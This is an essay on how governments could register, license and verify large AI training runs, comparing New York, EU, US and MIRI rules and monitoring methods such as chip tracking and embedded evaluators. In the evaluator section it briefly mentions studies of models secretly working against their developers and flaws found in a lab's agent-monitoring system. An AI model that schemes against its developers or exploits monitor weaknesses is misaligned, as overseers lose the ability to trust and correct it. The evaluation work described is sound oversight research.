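A government can enforce a compute threshold only if it knows which companies are near it and what they plan to train. It can find out in several ways, and people often call them all "registration". It can require companies to register their names, owners and contacts. It can require them to register each large model, or to report each large training run before they start it. Or it can require a licence, so that a company has to wait for an answer before going ahead.

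Of the four duties, only a licence requires a company to wait for approval before it trains its model. A company that has to register can go ahead even if officials never read its form. New York, the EU, the Biden administration and MIRI have each written rules that fit one of the four duties fairly well.

| | Registering a company: New York | Registering a model: EU | Reporting a planned run: US order of 2023, no longer in force | Licence to train: MIRI's draft treaty |
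|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with revenue above $500 million | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP for the EU market | Companies developing, or intending to develop, models above 10^26 FLOP | The state where the run would take place, for runs above 10^22 FLOP |
| When | By 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will cross it | On an ongoing basis, plans included | Before the run starts |
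| What they file | Names, addresses, owners and contacts | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | Training plans, security measures, safety test results, who holds the weights | All training code and data, and an estimate of the FLOP |
| Who sees it | A state office, which publishes a list of companies | The European Commission, which has to publish a list of models | The federal government | The treaty's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors |
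| If nobody files | $1,000 a day | Fines; the Commission can classify the model itself | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | The run is illegal |

Registration has wide support. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute compared 17 AI policies and proposals and found that 11 required registration, nine required outside audits and four limited compute. Four of the 11 would make developers register without requiring them to prove that their systems were safe. Registration may be popular because it commits a government to very little.

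### Registering a company

New York will soon have a true register, though only of companies. From 1 January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Under the wider law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so the duty to register can apply before the model is finished.

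The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three people to contact, and its owners. A private company must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, and a publicly traded one only holders of at least 50%. The companies share the cost of running the scheme. New York has opened the filing portal, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, but WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that the office in charge made its first full-time hire only in September 2026.

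The state learns nothing from this about what a company is training. An official who heard a rumour about a huge training run would know whom to call, but would have no records to check the company's answer against.

The penalty for not filing is also small. A company that ignored the duty for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company the law covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register. For other failures, such as not reporting a serious incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums may be enough to persuade a company with nothing to hide to file, but they would hardly deter one that expected a pause to cost it billions.

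People often object that registers burden small firms. New York avoids this with its revenue test, but that test would work as poorly in a pause as the similar one in Anthropic's framework. At about $6 million worth of chips for every 10^25 FLOP, a start-up could use $120 million worth on a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earn almost nothing, and never have to register. A spending test would be better for finding large training runs. According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, the version of the act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. That version would probably have covered this start-up.

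California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses the same thresholds as New York's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, but it has no register. It is a disclosure law that requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a transparency report when they release a new model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes these two requirements as identical in both states. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

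Both states also receive a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment the company has made of catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. These summaries are the closest either state comes to being told about a model before its release, but they cover models the company is already using, so they need not mention the one it plans to train next.

Anthropic supported these state laws, but it now argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone is no longer enough and that governments should have the power to block dangerous deployments. This would go far beyond disclosure, but it would still restrict release rather than training.

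### Registering a model

The EU registers models. The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. It starts when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when it becomes known that the model will. The developer sends the Commission information showing that the model meets the threshold, through a confidential online platform called EU SEND. The developer can also argue that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks.

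If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A developer therefore gains no time by making a weak argument. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, leaving out trade secrets.

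A developer that fails to report risks a larger penalty in the EU than in New York. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, more than 800 times the New York penalty for a year of not reporting. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

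Companies supply the figures in any such register themselves, which is its obvious weakness. Since August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests asked about safety and security, and their recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

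Some of those companies may not have broken the law, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Still, there were more than 30 of them, which suggests that many companies file little until asked. New York has less power to ask for information. It has set up a public research centre to test AI models independently, but the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

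China registers algorithms and services. Since 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion has had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The filing covers the type of algorithm, what the company uses it for, and a self-assessment of its safety. The administration publishes a list of the filed algorithms. In August 2023, China extended the system to generative AI services for the public. If the service could influence public opinion, the company also has to carry out a security assessment. In practice, companies wait for the authorities to accept this filing before they launch, so it works much like a licence to release a model.

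The Future of Life Institute counted Chinese policy among those that require registration, which it defined as submitting details of a system before training and deployment. The Chinese rules meet only the deployment part of that definition. The 2023 measures contain no compute threshold and do not apply to models that a lab develops without offering them to the public, so a Chinese lab could train a model of any size for its own research without filing anything under them.

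### Reporting a run before it starts

The 2023 American order required companies to tell the government directly which models they were training or planning to train with more than 10^26 FLOP, how they were protecting the work from theft, who held the models' weights, and how the models had done in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defence.

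In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have turned this duty into quarterly reports covering plans for the next six months. Six months' notice is roughly what a government would want in a pause, since it leaves time to ask questions before a company has committed its chips. But a new president can revoke a duty that rests on an executive order, as President Trump did on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule.

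Proposals usually treat reporting as a step towards something stronger. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023), written for the Future of Life Institute before the first AI safety summit, advised governments to find out who had large concentrations of chips, require reports of large training runs, and develop licences for them. A few months earlier, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly had called for a national registry of large models. Under their proposal, companies would give the government basic information about their models, much of it in confidence, but would not need its approval first. Such a registry would be useful even to a government with no plans for a pause, because it would already know which companies to contact if it ever had to order a halt quickly.

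A good report lets officials check the company's arithmetic. It would give the number of parameters and training tokens, the number and type of chips, where they are, and the start and end dates. It would also state whether the company is building on an existing model and how much compute that model took. Suppose a company plans a model with 320 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens of text, and 10,000 H100s running for 87 days (about 7.5 million seconds). Officials can estimate the size of the run from the model:

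6 × (3.2 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

They can also estimate it from the chips, assuming 40% of full speed:

10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.5 × 10^6) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

If the company claimed that the same chips would do only 9 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, that would imply they were running at about 1% of full speed, and somebody should ask why. This comparison can catch a company that changes only one number, but catching one that falsifies all its numbers consistently takes physical checks on chips and buildings.

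The rules also have to specify how to count operations. Scher and colleagues would count the operations a chip performs or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Otherwise a company could halve its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic and converting the count to 16-bit operations.

### Asking permission to train

The Existential Risk Observatory wants to require a licence for every frontier model that its cap allows. To get one, a developer would have to let evaluators test the model several times during training and again afterwards, for abilities such as deceiving people, hacking, and helping to make biological weapons. Auditors would examine the company, the model before its release, and the applications built on it. The Observatory wants governments or public institutes to run the evaluations once they can.

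Taken literally, these conditions can't apply to a licence to start training, because they require tests of a partly trained model. The authority would have to grant the licence in stages. A company would get permission for the first part of a run, submit the model for testing, and continue only if the results were acceptable. This would require much more staff than issuing a permit once, and expensive chips might sit idle while the company waited for the results.

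Article IV of MIRI's draft treaty describes a licence in more detail. It applies to runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and larger runs are illegal. The state must report each run, so a company would presumably file through its own government. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site then have to approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on a list approved by the treaty's technical body.

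Developers often adjust a run while it is under way, so the technical body would agree beforehand which small changes they may make. The body could ask for copies of the model at any stage. If the model showed worrying abilities or behaviour, the body could order the developer to pause that run or every run of the same type.

A state that discovers an unauthorised run must stop and report it. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a developer could not excuse it by claiming afterwards that the model had a harmless purpose.

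Companies would object that handing over all their code and data gives away trade secrets. Scher and colleagues respond that reviewers would read the material on site or through a secure system that logs their access, and that inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. Existing laws also protect filings. New York, for instance, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its freedom-of-information law.

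These protections work better for data than for ideas. A Chinese inspector who reads an American company's training code will still remember how it works, and the technical body would share information about declared runs with both governments anyway. Inspectors who take home a more efficient training method cause commercial harm and also weaken the compute threshold in both countries.

MIRI's draft limits the damage because it bans frontier runs, so companies would never file the code for them, and allows other runs to use only approved methods. But a company would presumably have to show the technical body any new method it wanted approved. A report giving only the model's size, the chips used and the dates of the run would reveal far less. MIRI asks for code because it also wants to restrict research into better methods, so a pause that limited only compute could leave code out of the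 reports.

The burden on university groups is harder to defend. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, which uses only about $6,000 worth of chips, a group would have to submit all its code and data, then wait for an American and a Chinese inspector to arrive and sign. The technical body could presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, which would help some groups. It might be better to ask for a short report between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and require approval only above that. The technical body would still learn the rough number and size of runs, although it would see less of how methods were improving.

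The double approval also lets each government delay its rival's work for commercial reasons. The other government could retaliate by doing the same. The threat of retaliation might deter both governments, or the delays might stop nearly all training above 10^22 FLOP.

A licence depends much more than a register does on how good the authority is. A slow registration office leaves the government badly informed, whereas a slow licensing office stops harmless research and a careless one gives official approval to a dangerous run. People who broadly agree about the risks of AI can still disagree about licences because they expect different things of the people who would issue them.

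### A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the company with 10,000 H100s wants to start its run in January 2027 and sell the model in Europe and New York. It has annual revenue of $2 billion and has never trained anything larger.

Under EU law, the company doesn't need permission to train the model, but it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It knows this from its own plan, so it can't wait until the run reaches that threshold, about a third of the way through. It can argue that a model of this size no longer matches the most advanced ones, which might well be true. Unless the Commission agrees, the company has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft. It also has to keep technical documentation, including the compute and energy it used, in case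 the AI Office asks for it.

The two-week deadline would be too long for a pause. With 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000, the company could finish the run in under nine days, so it could settle on the plan, train the model and still notify the Commission on time. The company might also escape the duty if the EU raises its threshold, which the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes as under review.

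The company has no obligations for this run in New York or California because the model is below 10^26 FLOP, and neither law applies to models below that threshold, whatever the company's revenue. The answer changes if the run builds on an existing model. New York adds the compute for the original training to that of any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so 3 × 10^25 FLOP of further training on a model that took 8 × 10^25 would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. With $2 billion in revenue, the company would then have to register. Its registration statement would list its owners and contacts but would not mention the run.

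Under MIRI's draft, the run is 30 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP, and no filing would make it legal. The technical body could grant an exception for something like a safety evaluation or medical technology, but the United States or China could veto it. To stay below the limit, the company could shrink the model to 58 billion parameters and the training text to 2.8 trillion tokens. It would then have to submit its code and data and get both inspectors' approval. If it instead continued training a model from before the treaty, it could use no more than 10^23 FLOP.

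The Observatory would not allow the run either, since it exceeds even the original cap of 2.2 × 10^25.

### Splitting a run or moving it abroad

A company might try to avoid a filing by dividing one large training run into several small ones. Rules usually address this by counting the runs' combined compute. The EU threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for a model, according to the Commission's guidelines, reproduced by PPC Land (2025). New York counts compute in a similar way.

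The EU's approach works less well when several companies train the same model in turn. Somebody who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission set this limit high to spare the many people who make small changes to existing models. But if one company trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, two others could each add 9 × 10^24 without passing the limit. The final model would have used 60% more training compute than the original, and only the first company would have had to notify anyone.

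MIRI's draft also has a gap, because it sets limits for each run. Read literally, it would let a developer carry out 100 post-training runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP on the same model, each just small enough to need no approval. Together they would use nine times the compute allowed for post-training. MIRI surely does not intend this, and a rule that adds up all of a model's training would prevent it.

A company could also train a large model and register only a smaller one made from it. The European Commission's guidelines address this by requiring developers of distilled or compressed versions to count the compute that went into the original model, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Such a rule would be too broad for a ban, but in a register it only adds some paperwork for developers.

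A company that trains its model in another country must still follow the EU's or New York's rules if it wants to sell there. The EU's duties apply to anyone who puts a model on its market, and developers based elsewhere have to appoint a representative in the EU. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters.

However, a lab that trains abroad and sells nothing in Europe or New York doesn't have to file in either place, and that lab may be the most worrying one during a pause. A government could require its own companies to report large runs anywhere in the world, and cloud providers to report large runs by foreign customers. It would still need the cooperation of the state where a foreign lab is located to learn about runs on the lab's own chips. Under MIRI's draft, each state is responsible for every run on its territory,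 so a company that wanted to avoid filing would have to find a country outside the treaty with enough chips.

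## Monitoring large training runs

Before relying on a company's filing, an authority has to check that the declared chips are doing the declared work and that no undeclared chips are in use elsewhere. It also has to detect violations early enough to act. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, and *AI breakout time* applies the same idea to a pause. The longer a violator would need to exceed the limit, the more time inspectors have to notice.

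Koopmanschap and Barten divide monitoring into three tasks: tracking new chips into monitored sites, making sure the chips there do nothing forbidden, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention goes to the monitored sites, but they expect monitoring to fail first with the undeclared chips.

### From the factory to the data centre

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. An authority with inspectors at these firms could count each new chip and follow it through testing, packaging and installation.

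Under MIRI's draft treaty, a factory that inspectors cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips. Governments must give 14 days' notice and get approval before anyone moves chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. Chip sales go ahead by default only between member countries, which gives other countries a reason to join.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million to their owners, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Although that is only 5% of the stock, the danger depends on the number of missing chips. If 10,000 of them were in one building and ran like H100s at 40% of full speed, they could reach MIRI's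 limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days.

Most owners have good reasons to keep records. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that a business that buys $10 million of computers will report them to the tax authorities to get large tax savings. Smugglers keep no such records. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI study, Barnett (2026) therefore wants governments to require new chips to prove their location in order to work. One method relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in a known place within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of that server. This would show when a new chip had left its data centre, but it would not locate the millions of chips sold without the feature.

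### The limit of 16 chips

MIRI would require every group of chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored site. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work on the same job over slower links. Three ordinary eight-H100 servers in one building would be over the limit.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit their limits on training. At half of its full 16-bit speed, a cluster of this size does

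16 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 operations a second

It therefore needs about 15 days to reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach the ban at 10^24. With 8-bit arithmetic, the times fall to roughly a week and two years.

The weakness of this limit is that many small clusters could train a model together over the internet. MIRI's cap on total memory, 1,280 gigabytes, is meant to make this harder. Barnett suggests that if methods for such distributed training improve, governments could lower the limit or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled adversary might evade detection.

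Countries would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared sites, and would update their lists at least every 90 days. Big data centres would not have to move or change owners. A university with 24 H100s might have to send them to a larger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version that starts with sites above 100,000 chips, which have ten days, and gives those above 10,000 another 30 days. This would give intelligence agencies the time they need to find smaller sites, but it would also give their owners more time to hide chips.

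Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. Nobody can find a cluster of 17 chips from outside, so at the bottom of the range the rule would depend on sales records and on most owners obeying the law.

### Telling training from serving

A pause lets companies keep running their existing models without changing the parameters, which is called inference, so a busy data centre is not evidence of cheating. In training, thousands of chips work on different pieces of text and must combine their corrections to the parameters before the next step. In inference, small groups of chips can answer different users, and little data needs to pass between the groups.

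Training a large model needs much faster connections between chips than serving one does. If inspectors replace the fast cables in a data centre with slow ones, its owner can go on serving models but can't train a large one efficiently. This is cheap and easy to check, and inspectors learn nothing about users. But it works only if training methods stay roughly as they were in 2025, and both large companies and small groups keep publishing better ways to train over slow connections.

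Inspectors can also measure a site's electricity use, heat and network traffic, and compare them with the work the company has declared. A stricter check is to repeat some of that work. The company keeps copies of the model from different points in the run, together with the code and data used between them. Inspectors choose a stretch at random, so that the company can't predict which part will be checked. They then rerun that stretch on chips they trust and see whether they get the same parameters.

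Mechanisms on the chips could report how the chips are being used, so fewer inspectors would have to stay on site. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a version secure against a competent state would take two to five years, and they saw little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. They think engineers could fit such mechanisms to existing chips in one or two years, provided someone is already tracking them.

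If none of this is convincing enough, the chips have to be switched off, which inspectors can easily confirm. Koopmanschap and Barten's view that monitored sites are a solved problem relies on this last resort. They are right, but a government that had to switch off its data centres to reassure a rival would lose the existing AI services that a pause is supposed to protect.

### Chips that can only run existing models

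In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed avoiding the problem by changing the chips. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would serve models quickly but handle the other operations needed for training too poorly to be practical for it. Owners would phase out the old chips as new ones arrived. The researchers studied a scenario in which the United States and China both want a ten-year pause, as long as each can verify that the other is pausing.

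The proposal addresses a problem that inspections don't. In an ordinary pause, companies go on buying chips that can train models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that the later a country began to cheat, the faster it would catch up with the frozen frontier, even if it had complied until then. If its stock of chips doubled every year, a secret training run that would have taken 12 months at the start of the pause would take six weeks after three years, and inspectors would have only that long to notice it. MIRI proposes letting the treaty's council cap chip production. A hardwired pause would let production grow, since the new chips couldn't train large models.

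The start-up Taalas already makes such chips, building a model's parameters into the circuits. According to AI Central, switching to a new model requires changing only two of about 100 metal layers, and Taalas says it can start shipping about two months after receiving the model. Chips like this sell poorly when models go out of date in months, but a long pause would remove that drawback.

Building a model into a chip would also create a new problem. If people learned how to make the model safer during the pause, nobody could install the improvement on chips that had the old version built in. The researchers mention chips that would run only approved models. If these could load a new version, an approved improvement would reach users, but the pause would then depend on a digital lock that somebody might break, rather than on what the circuits can physically do.

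The other drawbacks affect both chip companies and everyone else. At the 2025 price of an H100, the world's 20.2 million AI chips would have cost more than $600 billion. AI chips typically last only a few years, so a slow phase-out would waste little of that money, but a quick one would waste a lot. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers (the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday) discuss further drawbacks. Governments would need a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of factories. Companies that already have frontier models could become protected monopolies. Other research would slow down too, although they suggest internationally run "preserves" where scientists could use the old chips for declared work. Alignment researchers would also need the preserves, since many of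 their experiments train models.

A ten-year pause may be too optimistic. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which is very hard to disguise as other work. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take 1,000 in just over four years, or in about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. A cluster of 1,000 chips is much easier to hide. The phase-out helps because hidden chips wear out and nobody can replace them. A ten-year pause would therefore depend on chips wearing out faster than methods improve. The length of the pause does depend on gains in efficiency, according to the proposal.

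Inspectors would still have to monitor the old chips until the new ones are plentiful, and Fithian says the tools for this will probably take some time to become reliable.

### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

A large training run also needs many people, and they leave records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes relying mainly on these people and records for monitoring. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the frontier companies of both countries. They could walk around the data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and logs of chip activity, but could not change anything. Most of these records already exist, because companies log their experiments and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data.

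Inspectors could begin with the jobs that use the most compute and have AI agents search the rest for signs of a violation. They could also enforce rules that can't be checked by measuring chips, such as a ban on improving a model's coding ability after pretraining. Choussat and Khoja, both at the Center for AI Safety, conclude that governments could start without any new technology.

No government has inspectors of this kind. The closest equivalent is the embedded evaluators companies have invited in since September. Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators argued in an open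 letter against assessing a lab while doing other significant business with it.

In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can ask for the removal of only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

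OpenAI has given less. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The researchers had deep access to code and documents, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company could redact, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

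On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR examines misaligned behaviour in one very large reinforcement learning run, Transluce spends six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says the terms balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

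Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks their access is nowhere near an employee's. They can't read the company's internal chat and can talk to only some of the staff, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October also consider the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised it. Zvi later made part of this complaint about both companies, arguing that even well-meaning labs have intellectual property to hide.

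Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to the promise, but it is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time just keeping up. Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, but large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell is probably right that six people are too few to judge whether a model is safe. Checking that a company has kept to a pause is simpler, because a forbidden run would be one of the company's largest projects. Six people with full access to the records of its chips might well be enough to detect one.

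No evaluator at either company has that task. Evaluators also work by the company's permission, which it could withdraw. OpenAI kept an escort beside two researchers from American nonprofits, so it would presumably resist Chinese inspectors much harder, and only a government could overrule it.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Inspectors see only the places they can enter, so an authority needs information from people who know about a secret project to find it. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Officials could interview many of them regularly, and might notice if a number of them left for an unknown employer. MIRI's draft would protect and reward people who report violations.

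In October OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story, reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. To protect staff who speak to inspectors, a law on monitoring would have to state clearly that telling an inspector about a training run does not break a duty of confidentiality.

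Intelligence agencies can search for large data centres using satellite images and electricity records. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. With 1,000 chips, the equipment could belong to a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four below that level. Electricity records can also be ambiguous, because crypto mines and factories use a lot of power day and night too.

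Those results assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be hard to hide. Their estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

### Which methods are ready

Koopmanschap and Barten don't grade each method, but their conclusions, together with the estimates above, suggest how ready each of them is:

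| Method | What it can show | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and records at chip factories | How many new chips there are and where they go | Usable now, while few companies make chips |
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Which chips are on site and whether they are on | Usable now |
| Slow connections between chips | That a site can serve models but not easily train large ones | Simple, but better training methods could defeat it |
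| Repeating declared work | That a run was as declared | Designs exist; details and costs are unsettled |
| Checks built into chips | Where a chip is and what it is doing | Prototypes; perhaps two to five years from resisting a state |
| Inference-only chips | That new chips can't train frontier models | One-model chips exist, but governments would have to convert the industry |
| Satellites and electricity records | Where undeclared sites are | Fairly reliable from about 10,000 chips if nobody hides them |

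Most of the usable monitoring methods are old. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Governments lack a way to monitor chips that doesn't require so many people on site.

Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They leave out lawsuits, commercial pressure and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, any of which could stop a technically feasible scheme. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the two countries use their existing talks on AI to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

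### What delay costs

Barnett describes how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, and sorts these ways by how easily they could be reversed. Governments that refused inspections or failed to punish violations could later change their minds. Recovering chips that had spread to many small owners would be difficult, as would regaining control of chip production once more countries had factories. Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo improvements in training methods or to take back a dangerous model.

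Monitoring is designed to catch training, so the worst case is a dangerous model that has already been trained. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. The parameters of the best models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits in the 1,280 gigabytes that MIRI would leave unmonitored. If a future open model of that size were dangerous, people could legally run it on chips that no inspector visited. Deleting a model that a company had kept to itself wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because nobody knows how to prove to another country that no copies remain.

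Barnett advises starting with measures that cost little and don't commit anyone to a pause. Governments would take a census of chips, restrict exports of chip-making machines, and fund research on monitoring. They would also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead. This limit would keep chips easy to locate, but it would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few big companies.

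Barnett says there is no clear point of no return, so governments may learn only afterwards that they waited too long. That is a reason to act early, but the argument is hard to test because anyone could make it in any year. The case for a chip census is stronger because it doesn't depend on when that point comes. Counting chips is cheaper before they spread, and the records would help to stop smuggling even if nobody ordered a pause.

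### Privacy and state power

Data centres hold private conversations, trade secrets and sometimes military work, so monitoring them threatens privacy. The risk depends on the method. Slow cables and electricity meters reveal almost nothing about users, but an inspector who reran a day of a model's responses to users would need the questions they had typed. An authority could avoid this by rerunning only training. Engineers are also developing cryptographic proofs that would let a company show what it had trained without handing over its data, but these are unfinished, so the monitoring that governments could start today is also the most intrusive.

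Choussat and Khoja argue that governments can steal trade secrets anyway, because staff change jobs and talk, and spies can bribe them or break into networks. They may be right, but companies would still object to making theft easier. For military sites, MIRI would allow more automatic checks and less access for foreigners, so the most suspicious buildings would get the least inspection. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

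MIRI's proposal would not monitor home computers, but if training methods kept improving, these computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring them morally undesirable, which is one reason they propose restricting research instead. In a very long pause, a government would have to limit either what people do on their own computers or what researchers may study.

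A government could also abuse the system, for example by using a register of chips and a list of AI researchers to shut down a critic's company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which develops such methods, acknowledges that people could use them to do harm. Scher and colleagues reply that if a company built a superintelligence and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. They also note that the American government already inspects nuclear plants and conducts extensive surveillance. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international control as safeguards.

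This reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant will see the monitoring as a new state power that brings little in return. The safeguards also protect some countries better than others. The United States and China must both agree before MIRI's council acts, so neither could turn the system against the other. But the draft allows for mechanisms to let the council switch off chips remotely when it can't verify that their owner is complying, and India or France would have no vote on that unless the two governments let them join.

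## Paying for alignment research and checking that it is done

A pause in training does not by itself produce alignment research, even if inspectors confirm that companies are complying. Somebody has to pay researchers, give them chips and models to work with, and check afterwards what the money bought. A government could fund the work through grants, a levy on AI companies, or a rule that companies devote a fixed share of their budgets or chips to safety. To decide how much to ask for, it would need to know how much people already spend, which is hard to find out.

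### What people spend now

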